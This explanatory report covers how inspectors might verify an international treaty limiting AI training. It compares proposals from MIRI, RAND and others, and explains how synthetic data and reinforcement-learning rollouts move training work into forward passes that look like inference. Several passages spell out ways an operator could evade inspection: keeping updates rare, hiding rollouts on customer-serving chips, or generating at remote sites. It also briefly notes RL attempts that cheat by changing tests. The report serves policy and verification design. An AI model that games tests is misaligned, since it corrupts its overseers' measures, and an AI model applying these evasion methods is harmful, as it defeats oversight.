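# Inspecting and auditing AI compute to verify a treaty, and the problem of synthetic data and reinforcement-learning rollouts

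## Training, inference and the checks a treaty would need

Compute verification means finding out what the owner of a large set of AI computers does with them, and being able to show this to others. Its main proposed use is checking compliance with a treaty that limits the training of advanced AI. Signatories would want evidence that their rivals were complying, and much of it would have to come from the computers. The company or state that runs the computers is the operator, and the party that checks its claims is the inspector. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier. No such treaty is in force, but engineers and policy researchers have produced proposals, a few prototypes and some laboratory tests, most of them in 2025 and 2026.

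Most chips that run AI models can also train new ones, according to the *Summary* of verification work by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. An operator's claim to only run existing models may be true, but the data center would look much the same if it were false. To test the claim, an inspector has to know how training differs from running a model, both inside the chip and on the cables.

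### Forward passes, backward passes and what they cost

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Text enters and leaves as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

In a forward pass, the chip runs the tokens so far through the model's weights, layer by layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes in a row. The chip stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Using a model this way is inference, whatever the output is later used for, and it doesn't change the weights.

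Gradient-based training, the method behind current language models, adds a backward pass and an optimizer update to the forward pass. After a forward pass over some training text, the software measures how badly the model predicted each token. The backward pass works back from that error through the layers to compute the gradient, which indicates in which direction and how far each weight should change. The optimizer update then applies these changes, and the cycle repeats with new text. The optimizer usually keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight, so a model takes up several times as much memory during training as during inference.

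The compute needed for training and inference can be estimated by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For each token, each weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so N can be smaller than the total parameter count. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because at every layer the chip must work out how the error depends on that layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to process the preceding layer. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token. The optimizer update adds little, since it happens once per batch of many thousands of tokens. Both estimates leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another,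 which grows with the length of the text, so they are too low for very long inputs.

The developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar estimate of 3 × 10^24.

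Running the finished model over the same number of tokens would take a third as many FLOP as training it, about 1.1 × 10^24. A company with enough customers will use as many FLOP answering them as it used for training, so the total amount of computation in a building doesn't show whether the building is used for training or inference. The signs of training are the backward pass, the optimizer's extra memory and the traffic that gradients create. These signs miss part of the work of making a model, because some forward passes also serve training by generating text or trial answers for the same model or another one to learn from.

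### The data centre as an inspector meets it

The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the "H100-equivalent", based on Nvidia's H100, which performs 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory next to the processor holds the model's weights and the cache. A typical server has eight H100s. Newer designs join 72 chips in one rack, with links fast enough that the rack behaves almost like a single machine and can hold a model far too big for any one chip.

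Two networks connect the racks. The faster one, the backend, is largely for training. Each group of chips learns from a different slice of the text, and before every update the groups must combine their gradients to keep all copies of the model identical. Some operators also use the backend to move key-value caches during inference. The slower network, the frontend, carries prompts in and answers out, and occasionally brings in new weights from storage.

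Training and inference move very different amounts of data. A gradient for a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a terabyte, while an answer of a thousand tokens is a few kilobytes. Because of this gap, several proposals would have inspectors unplug or throttle the backend. Scher and colleagues regard the gap as a real dividing line "using the algorithms of 2025", which is an important qualification. MIRI warns that indirect signs such as power draw and bandwidth are hard to make robust against an operator trying to cheat, especially as engineers get better at spreading a training run across many sites.

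### Why the chips, and how to find them

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power comes from heavy equipment in a known place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, lists five reasons to start verification with compute. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large sites are easy to detect, owners can deny others access to chips in a way they cannot with a copied file, and chips can be counted. Few companies make them, and one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

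Inspectors would need to know where the chips are before they could check how they are used. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, states would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Monitors at the factories would record new chips. For existing chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of confirming location. States could immediately begin allowing inspectors to visit, count the chips and leave cameras behind. Alternatively, location could be verified remotely by timing a chip's reply to a server,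 since a fast enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. However, a capable state could extract the chip's secret key and fake the reply. Satellite images offer a partial check. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found that they did not always match. How well these methods work depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services would easily find sites of 100,000 chips and would probably find sites of 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty with those below 100.

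Declared compute consists of chips that an operator has reported and opened to inspection, and all other chips are undeclared. All the proposals make this distinction because the two kinds require almost entirely different methods. Inspectors can learn about declared chips from cables, meters and logs, but they can learn about undeclared chips only from spies, satellites, sales records and informants.

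### From weight snapshots to six layers

The first detailed design came from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a well-known language model of the time. It assumes an operator who is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to be keeping them. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory, as evidence of what the chip was computing. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector would pick chips at random, take their snapshots and, together with the operator, check that re-running the training described in a transcript would have produced those weights. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

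Verification relies heavily on random sampling, which is good at catching large training runs because they need many chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 1% of an operator's chips and left a trace on each of them. An inspector who examined 500 chips picked at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding no trace of the run.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in his plan. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features it needs. The plan would also miss small training runs. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. He offered the design as a list of problems to solve, including how to prove that a given transcript, and no other, produced a given set of weights.

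Researchers proposed more verification methods after 2023. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. A state can use some of them alone, while others need access for inspectors or agreement on the hardware itself. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI addressed the inference claim directly in their *Mechanisms* report, first published in November 2024. They propose having data centres log what their chips do, re-running a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and classifying workloads from power draw and bandwidth. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built checking hardware.

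Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of these checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews. They split the inspector's job into four questions. Were the declared models and outputs produced as the operator claims? Do those models, data and code have the properties the rules require? Has the operator accounted for all use of its known data centres? Does anyone have a hidden data centre? They then describe six layers of checks, each of which, if fully built, could in their view answer all four questions without the others.

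| Layer | What it would do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Off-chip network taps | Devices on the cables capture data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
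| Off-chip analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments give a site's total activity, and inspectors test whether the declared work is genuine and adds up to that total | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations under legal protection | Results depend on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are |
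| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence activities | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Some layers are much closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect a determined state to be able to get around the three technical layers until there has been much more research and testing. A treaty signed tomorrow would rely mostly on informants, interviewees and spies. These sources are a reasonable place to start, though nobody can say in advance how often they would expose a disciplined programme with a small staff. Baker and colleagues also deliberately consider only the use of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes smaller projects.

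### What two current proposals would have inspectors check

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI comes closest to a treaty text. States would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits would need prior approval, and smaller runs would not.

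These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with three times the compute the top limit allows, and the authors count 50 to 100 existing models that had passed that limit by mid-2025. They chose the limits partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and describe them as guesses that need more study. The limits do fit the size of cluster that could stay undeclared. Sixteen H100s, running in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But they would reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in about ten weeks, so the size rule would do much less to stop someone from illegally improving an old model than from building a new one.

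For a run in the middle band, the operator would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques from an agreed list. They could ask for copies of the model during training but could not take any storage device out of the building.

Article VII of the draft provides for continuous on-site checks of everything else on declared chips and leaves the choice of method to a technical body. Candidates include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of each workload, and replay, which means re-running declared work to confirm that it gives the declared result. The technical body could also cap the chips' speed or the bandwidth between them. If no available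 method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

The draft depends on two assumptions, one about algorithms and one about inference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so that after two years a run of roughly 10^23 FLOP would do what 10^24 did before. They would therefore also ban much research on AI methods, which is by far the most contentious part of the draft. They also assume that running existing models is fairly harmless. Writing in August 2025, they judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. They conceded that if this changed, inspectors would have to police inference too, by more invasive means. This judgement is the part of the draft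 most vulnerable to the progress models have made since.

Plan A is a scenario published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit behind the earlier forecast *AI 2027*. The group's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the first year in detail. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and within a year the accounting covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but existing models keep running while each side fits the other's data centres with devices that check for new training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that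 the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Training resumes in 2030 with almost all research open to view, though what users do with the models stays private.

The pause in that first year amounts to an inference-only rule. Declared compute may run approved models, whose exact weights are on a register, but may not train models. A single confirmed training step violates this rule, so inspectors don't have to add up how much training took place, as they would under the MIRI draft, which allows some. This probably makes it easier to inspect an individual chip, but the inspection then depends on what counts as training, because a chip that produces practice answers for a model being trained somewhere else performs only forward passes.

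The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing for Plan A, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring devices would take one to two years to get ready. He also mentions having recommended grants to groups that build them. Hamamoto points out that the scenario itself gives a different figure, the 1% above, so the two should not be conflated. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The team puts the chance of the whole plan coming about at 3 to 15%.

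### Where governments stand in late 2026

No agreement binds any state to limit AI training or to let foreign inspectors check how it uses its chips. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their draft does not exist. According to *Money talks* (2026), a newsletter, AI governance was on the agenda of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, alongside access to chips, rare earths, Taiwan and Iran, but that is far from a negotiation about inspections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, has therefore changed his advice. On the podcast page by Rodriguez and Cox, he favours American regulation first, then an invitation to China to match it.

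Experts whom governments consult also disagree about whether the technology would work. When the UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered estimates for checks built into hardware, optimists estimated that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists said it was impossible. The board's brief represents its members' views, not the position of the United Nations.

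The push in 2026 has come largely from industry and small engineering firms. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo, which sells this kind of engineering and so has a commercial interest in the matter, is building a pilot that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the rack's outputs. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures.

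## How synthetic data and rollouts put training work into forward passes

Developers now train models on text written by models as well as by people, and they let a model practise on tasks and learn from its own attempts. Both methods generate a great deal of text before any weight changes. An inspector looking for backward passes would miss this generation, even where it occupies most of the chips.

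### The synthetic-data pipeline

Synthetic data is text or other data that a model generates for use in training. A model generates candidate texts, a filter removes the bad ones, and the developer trains on the rest. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes several such pipelines that it used to make Beam, its first open-weight model. One started from technical questions in online posts. A model rewrote each question, leaving out personal details and changing the wording to avoid copying the post. A model then answered the question without access to the original site's accepted answer. The team scored both texts for correctness, completeness and other qualities, then discarded weak rewrites and wrong answers. It kept valid answers that used a different approach from the accepted one.

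Generation consists entirely of forward passes. Filtering does too if a model judges the outputs, but a filter that runs code to see whether it works needs only ordinary software. Backward passes and optimizer updates occur only when the developer trains on the outputs that remain. Only a text file moves from generation to training, so the two can happen on different machines, in different countries or years apart. The model that generates the text can also differ from the one being trained. Reflection used an earlier version of Beam to write worked examples for the later one, and a small model can learn from the output of a much larger one.

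### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating that a training run may repeat hundreds of times.

Each turn of the loop begins with a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs. The generating machines run the current model on every task several times. Each attempt, called a rollout, is a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer or, for an agent, a sequence of actions interleaved with the results its tools returned. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 rollouts per turn.

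The next step is scoring. For mathematics and code, a short program can compare the answer with the known solution or run tests. This takes very little time. In one stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to make models reason in Cantonese, scoring took 0.003 hours over 150 turns. Other tasks need a second model as judge, which requires more forward passes. Reflection used both methods. When an attempt at a programming task passed its tests, a judge model checked for signs of cheating, such as changes to the tests.

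The developer then turns scores into a learning signal. A common method compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other, and many developers drop it.

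The training machines run the selected rollouts through the model again, this time with a backward pass and an optimizer update. They send the new weights to the generating machines, and the next turn begins.

| Step | Synthetic data | Reinforcement learning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | A model writes or rewrites texts | The current model attempts each task many times | Forward passes |
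| Score | A judge model or a program grades the texts | A judge model or a program grades the attempts | Forward passes if a model judges, otherwise ordinary software |
| Select | The developer discards weak texts | The developer drops attempts that carry little signal | Ordinary software |
| Train | A model learns from the remaining texts | The current model learns from the remaining attempts | Forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates |
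| Return the weights | Not needed | The trainer sends new weights to the generating machines | Data transfer |

The generating machines run the same software that companies use to serve customers. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), for example, the rollouts come from a pool of standard servers that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service. Gholipour and colleagues, however, list differences in how developers use that software. A training run sends its tasks in large batches, returns to the same tasks later, and often records the probability of every token. The time to finish the whole batch matters more than the time to finish any one reply, and the weights keep changing during the run.

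### How much of the work is generation

The FLOP estimates for forward and backward passes give the share of compute that goes into generation. Suppose a model with N active parameters generates T tokens and the developer trains on a fraction f of them. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token, or 2NT in total. Training takes 6N FLOP for each token it uses, or 6NfT. The share of generation is therefore

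2N / (2N + 6Nf) = 1 / (1 + 3f)

If the developer trains on every generated token (f = 1), generation takes 25% of the FLOP. Training on a quarter of the tokens raises this to 57%, and training on a sixteenth raises it to 84%.

In real pipelines, generation's share of the compute can be higher or lower than this. The generator may be larger than the model in training. If it has ten times as many active parameters, generation takes 77% of the FLOP even when the developer trains on every token. A developer who trains on the same synthetic text four times has an f of 4, which lowers generation's share to 8% for two models of equal size. Trainers may also recompute intermediate results to save memory, as Jaghouar and colleagues did. This adds roughly one forward pass per trained token and, for models of equal size, lowers generation's share at f = 1 from 25% to 20%.

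*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses the same 2N and 6N to count the compute for training a model of 8.2 billion parameters on customer-service tasks. Over 50 batches, the model processed 2.49 billion tokens while generating rollouts and trained on 0.108 billion. This makes f about 0.04, and generation took 89% of the FLOP. Dropping groups with equal scores explains only part of this low fraction, because at least 8 of every 20 groups survived. The rest is probably because the count includes the conversation history again each time the model reads it at a new turn. A server that caches the history would do less work than this count suggests.

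Generation takes a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP, because it uses chips less efficiently. To add one token to an answer, a chip has to fetch all the active weights from memory, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for them. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on how fast a system can produce rollouts. In training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches a weight. Generating many answers at once narrows the gap. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) measured a 21-fold drop in time per token when the number of simultaneous rollouts per chip rose from 8 to 512. But rollouts differ in length, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed two models on agent tasks and found that three quarters of the rollouts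 were done within the first 30% of the generation phase.

Suppose a chip reaches 10% of its peak speed when generating and 40% when training. Each FLOP of generation then takes four times as long as a FLOP of training, and generation's share of chip-hours becomes 1 / (1 + 0.75f).

| Fraction of tokens trained on | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
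| 1/4 | 57% | 84% |
| 1/16 | 84% | 96% |

### What developers have measured

Most published measurements come from systems in which all the chips first generate and then all train, so the share of time spent generating equals its share of chip-hours. The lower figures tend to come from small models or short answers. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) and *SRT* (2026), for example, both report on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The higher figures come from long reasoning and agents.

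| Source | What ran | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Requests modelled on production use; the same with longer reasoning | 49% and 58% of time |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | 1.5-billion-parameter model on four chips | At least 50% of time |
| *SRT* | 1.5-billion-parameter model, average of four algorithms | 65% of time |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% of compute |
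| Gao and colleagues | Agents with 8 and 32 billion parameters | Over 70% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Long stage, models with 8 and 30 billion parameters | 81% and 87% of time |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | About 10,500 chips for four weeks | 80 to 84% of chips |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model, volunteers' machines | 82% of FLOP |
| Gill and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter customer-service agent | 89% of FLOP |

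Gholipour and colleagues also cite earlier studies that put the share of time at about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. These figures call for some caution because several come from papers that propose a way to speed up rollouts, which gives researchers a reason to pick settings where rollouts are slow. For Beam, Reflection reports that its own production run used between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every training chip. If all 10,500 chips ran for the full four weeks, they supplied about 7 million chip-hours, of which 5.6 to 6 million went into generating more than 100 million rollouts.

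Generation doesn't always take more time than training. In a short early stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, training took 41% of the larger model's time and generation took 23%. But across the whole project, reinforcement learning used 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, compared with 327 for all other training. This ratio was possible because the project started from existing models that other companies had already trained.

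Comparable figures for synthetic data are harder to find, perhaps partly because compute records can leave out the work of generating it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) itemises about 53,000 chip-hours for a model built for Indian languages, including an entry of only 8 chip-hours, but explicitly excludes the inference used for translation. An inspector relying on such a record could not tell how much generation went into the model.

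### Training on only some of the rollouts

The fraction f is partly the developer's choice. Xu and colleagues tested how far f can fall before the model learns less. Their method generates a large group of rollouts for each task and trains only on the subset whose scores vary most. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, and there are enough of both, that subset is half right answers and half wrong ones. They tested the method on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry questions.

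Training on a quarter of the rollouts, their models reached the standard method's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. In the two larger setups, both methods generated 512 rollouts per task, but the standard method trained on all of them and theirs trained on 128, so the gain did not come from extra generation. In a separate test on one small model, they generated 64 rollouts per task and varied how many they trained on. Accuracy held up well until they used only about four, a sixteenth of the total, and they call even that viable. Keeping only the highest-scoring rollouts worked worse than keeping a mixture, because the model no longer trained on examples of what to avoid.

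These results come from small models on tasks with checkable answers, and Xu and colleagues limit their claims to the one training algorithm they used, so the one-sixteenth figure may not hold in other settings. Other systems generate far more than they train on for an unrelated reason. They keep generating until they have enough groups that carry some signal to fill a batch. Gao and colleagues saw one training job produce up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as its nominal batch size. Jaghouar and colleagues also kept generating until they could fill a batch, and they welcomed the extra inference because it gave more volunteers work to do.

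Other researchers are trying to generate less. Gholipour and colleagues describe methods that predict which tasks will be too easy or too hard and skip them. One needed 75 to 79% fewer rollouts for similar results. Gill and colleagues stop a rollout once a small predictor forecasts its outcome with high confidence, which in one configuration halved the generated tokens and cut total FLOP by 47%. By their accounting, generation still took about 84% of the remaining FLOP, because they also trained on fewer tokens. Honest developers will use such methods to save money, but an operator who wanted to keep backward passes rare could accept wasteful generation.

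### Generating in one place and updating in another

Some systems keep generation and training on the same chips. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), every chip alternates between the two, and in *CTRL* (2026), both run side by side on each chip. Every chip in these systems performs backward passes at some point, so an inspector who sampled a few for long enough would see training. But if developers run generation on separate machines, those machines never perform a backward pass.

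The machines that generate rollouts need not be close to the ones that update the weights. In the INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues kept the updates on a cluster they trusted, while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on their own hardware. Each new set of weights was a 62-gigabyte file that took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers. Training continued during the transfer, so the rollouts came from weights at least two updates old. In earlier tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rollouts up to four updates old had given the same learning curve as fresh ones. With Reflection's Beam, the generating machines switched to new weights in the middle of a rollout, so one long answer could contain tokens from several versions of the model. The average token was five versions behind the trainer.

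Companies have commercial reasons to split the work this way. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a setup with trainers in one data centre and rollouts in another, meant to match production cases where the spare inference chips are elsewhere. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a central trainer sends frequent updates to machines that generate rollouts in other regions. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a platform where independent participants generate rollouts and leave them in shared online storage for a central trainer to collect.

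ROSE, a system built by Gao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, is the most awkward for an inspector because it runs rollouts on chips that are also serving customers. When the team replayed a day of real customer requests, the serving chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average, because companies buy enough chips for the busiest moments. ROSE uses the spare capacity for rollouts and frees it when customer demand rises. In tests with up to 64 serving chips, it always met the response-time targets. More than 95% of the weights stay the same from one update to the next, so the system sends only the changes, which took less than 20 seconds over an ordinary 20-gigabit link. A site like this would be serving approved models to real customers while also doing most of the computation for a reinforcement-learning run.

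### Changing weights and fixed weights

Rollouts normally come from a model that changes with every update. The first update produces a model that is not on the register of approved models, so any machine that runs it breaks an inference-only rule, even if it performs only forward passes. Inspectors can test whether a given output could have come from the registered weights. Jaghouar and colleagues already ran a check of this kind on their volunteers, to make sure that nobody substituted a model that needed less compute.

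An approved model can generate synthetic data without ever changing. What a chip computes in a forward pass depends on the weights, the input and the random numbers used to pick each token, not on the purpose of the request. If a student asks an approved model to solve an integral, and the operator's data team sends it the same integral the next day, the chips carry out the same multiplications and can return the same answer. The data team's request counts as training work only because the team then stores the answer in a training set. That happens after the chip has finished, so no measurement of the chip can reveal it.

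The requests themselves might hint that they are part of training work. A data pipeline may send a hundred thousand prompts built on one template, or ask for 64 answers to the same problem. But paying customers also send work in bulk, and an operator can vary the wording of its prompts. In a training run by Gill and colleagues, the agent practised on simulated customers played by OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini. Part of the reinforcement-learning run therefore reached the machines serving that model as ordinary-looking customer-service conversations.

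Fixed models can also do the scoring. Reflection made the final version of Beam by merging two specialised models. The new model attempted tasks, and one of the two specialists, with its weights frozen, read each attempt and supplied its own probabilities for every possible next token. Matching those probabilities was the new model's only source of reward. The specialists performed only forward passes during the merge. Registered models could score an unregistered model's attempts in the same way, although Reflection's specialists returned internal numerical states instead of text, and customers don't normally receive those states.

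An operator confined to registered weights could still imitate part of reinforcement learning by having the approved model attempt every task many times, then training another model on the successes. Reflection used a procedure of this kind to prepare Beam for reinforcement learning. But the operator could not keep updating the model that generates the attempts. A model learns most from tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and as it improves, it learns less from old attempts, which is why developers keep generating new ones. The tests with delayed weights involved lags of four or five updates, so they provide little evidence about a generator that stays frozen for hundreds. A rule that pins the weights would therefore hinder a cheating operator by pushing it from rollouts towards synthetic data, but it is unclear how much.

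### Conversations, agents and evaluations

When a chip generates an answer for a customer, the company may not yet have decided whether to train on the conversation. For example, a company might answer a question in March, store the exchange as its terms of service allow, and add it to a training set in November. An inspector who classified the work in March as serving a customer would have been right. If the customer rated the answer, the company also has a score, and the conversation has everything a rollout needs except that the model may have changed since. A rule that classifies forward passes by purpose would have to allow for the purpose changing months later, or else forbid training on stored conversations.

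Agents that work inside a company pose a different problem, because their output can serve training without becoming training text. To build practice tasks for Beam, Reflection had agents go through changes that programmers had made to public software. An agent worked out how to install each program, wrote tests to check whether the problem had been solved, ran them and fixed what failed. Customers pay for the same kind of ordinary programming work. Together with purchased, open-source and other machine-made tasks, these tasks gave Reflection a pool of several million, of which it kept nearly one million. The model in training learned from its attempts at the tasks and from the test results, not from the text the agents had written.

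Evaluations are a normal part of running a model responsibly, and a treaty would presumably encourage more of them, but their results can also be used in training. Before the INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a model barely improved on a set of mathematics problems until they removed those that were too easy or too hard for it. The screening involved eight attempts at each problem, and they dropped problems with a success rate above 50% or below 12.5%. For INTELLECT-2, they therefore used an existing model with 7 billion parameters to screen problems for the much larger model they were training. From the outside, this screening is a benchmark test that produces a list of numbers. Gill and colleagues ran three existing models 50 times on each of many benchmark tasks, then used the transcripts to train their outcome predictor. A log that labelled either job "evaluation" would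 be accurate but incomplete, so auditors would also have to trace how the results were used.

### The update as the dividing line

One could object that none of this moves the boundary. Generated text sits on a disk until a backward pass and an optimizer update use it to change some model's weights. A ban on updates is still a ban on training, and inspectors need only find the update. As a definition this is sound, and regulators have relied on it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and an emerging British code of practice. All three apply to training compute, and none attaches an obligation to inference. (Whether generation for training should count towards such a limit depends on how the rule is written.)

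The objection is strongest for new base models. Before any reinforcement learning, Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Every token a model learns from requires the same backward pass, whether a person or a model wrote it, and an operator cannot turn that work into inference.

The update is much harder to find once a capable base model exists. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay on verifying inference, points out that much of reinforcement learning is inference, so the update can be a small part of the work. Updates took between 11% and 20% of the FLOP or the chips in the runs by Gill and colleagues, by Jaghouar and colleagues and by Reflection, even though none of them had any reason to keep updates small. At a sixteenth of the tokens,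 and with the chip speeds assumed earlier, updates would take less than 5% of chip-hours. Inspectors could then find only forward passes on nineteen out of twenty chips in a training run. They would also need to account for the twentieth chip, which might be undeclared.

Rollouts give inspectors another chance to detect undeclared training. The developer must keep sending new weights to the generating machines throughout the run, and each delivery puts an unregistered model on a declared chip. Synthetic data from an approved model leaves the site once, as text, and doesn't require sending any new weights back.

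## Choosing the rule and counting compute towards it

Whether an operator breaks an agreement by generating a training set depends on how the drafters word the limit. They could cap the FLOP that go into any one model, forbid all training on declared compute, cap the share of compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities, or list the models operators may run. Inspectors would have to measure something different in each case.

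| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Synthetic data | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on FLOP per model | All the compute behind each model | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |
| Inference-only | Declared chips ran only approved weights and performed no updates | Legal if an approved model generates it | Illegal once the weights have changed |
| Cap on the capabilities share | The purpose and chip-hours of every job | Counts | Count |
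| List of approved models | Which weights produced each output | Legal if a listed model generates it | Illegal if the list covers every model that runs |

### Four possible rules

The MIRI draft relies on a cap on FLOP per model. The models with the most training compute tend to be the most capable, so compute is a useful stand-in for ability, though MIRI concedes that it is an imperfect one. Inspectors would have to add up all the compute used for a model, possibly spread over months and several sites. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. Inspectors can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reached and the running time. Or they can apply the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per training token. In a comparison of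 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The hardware method covers everything the chips did, including rollouts, but can't separate one use from another, while the parameter method covers only the work that somebody has decided to include.

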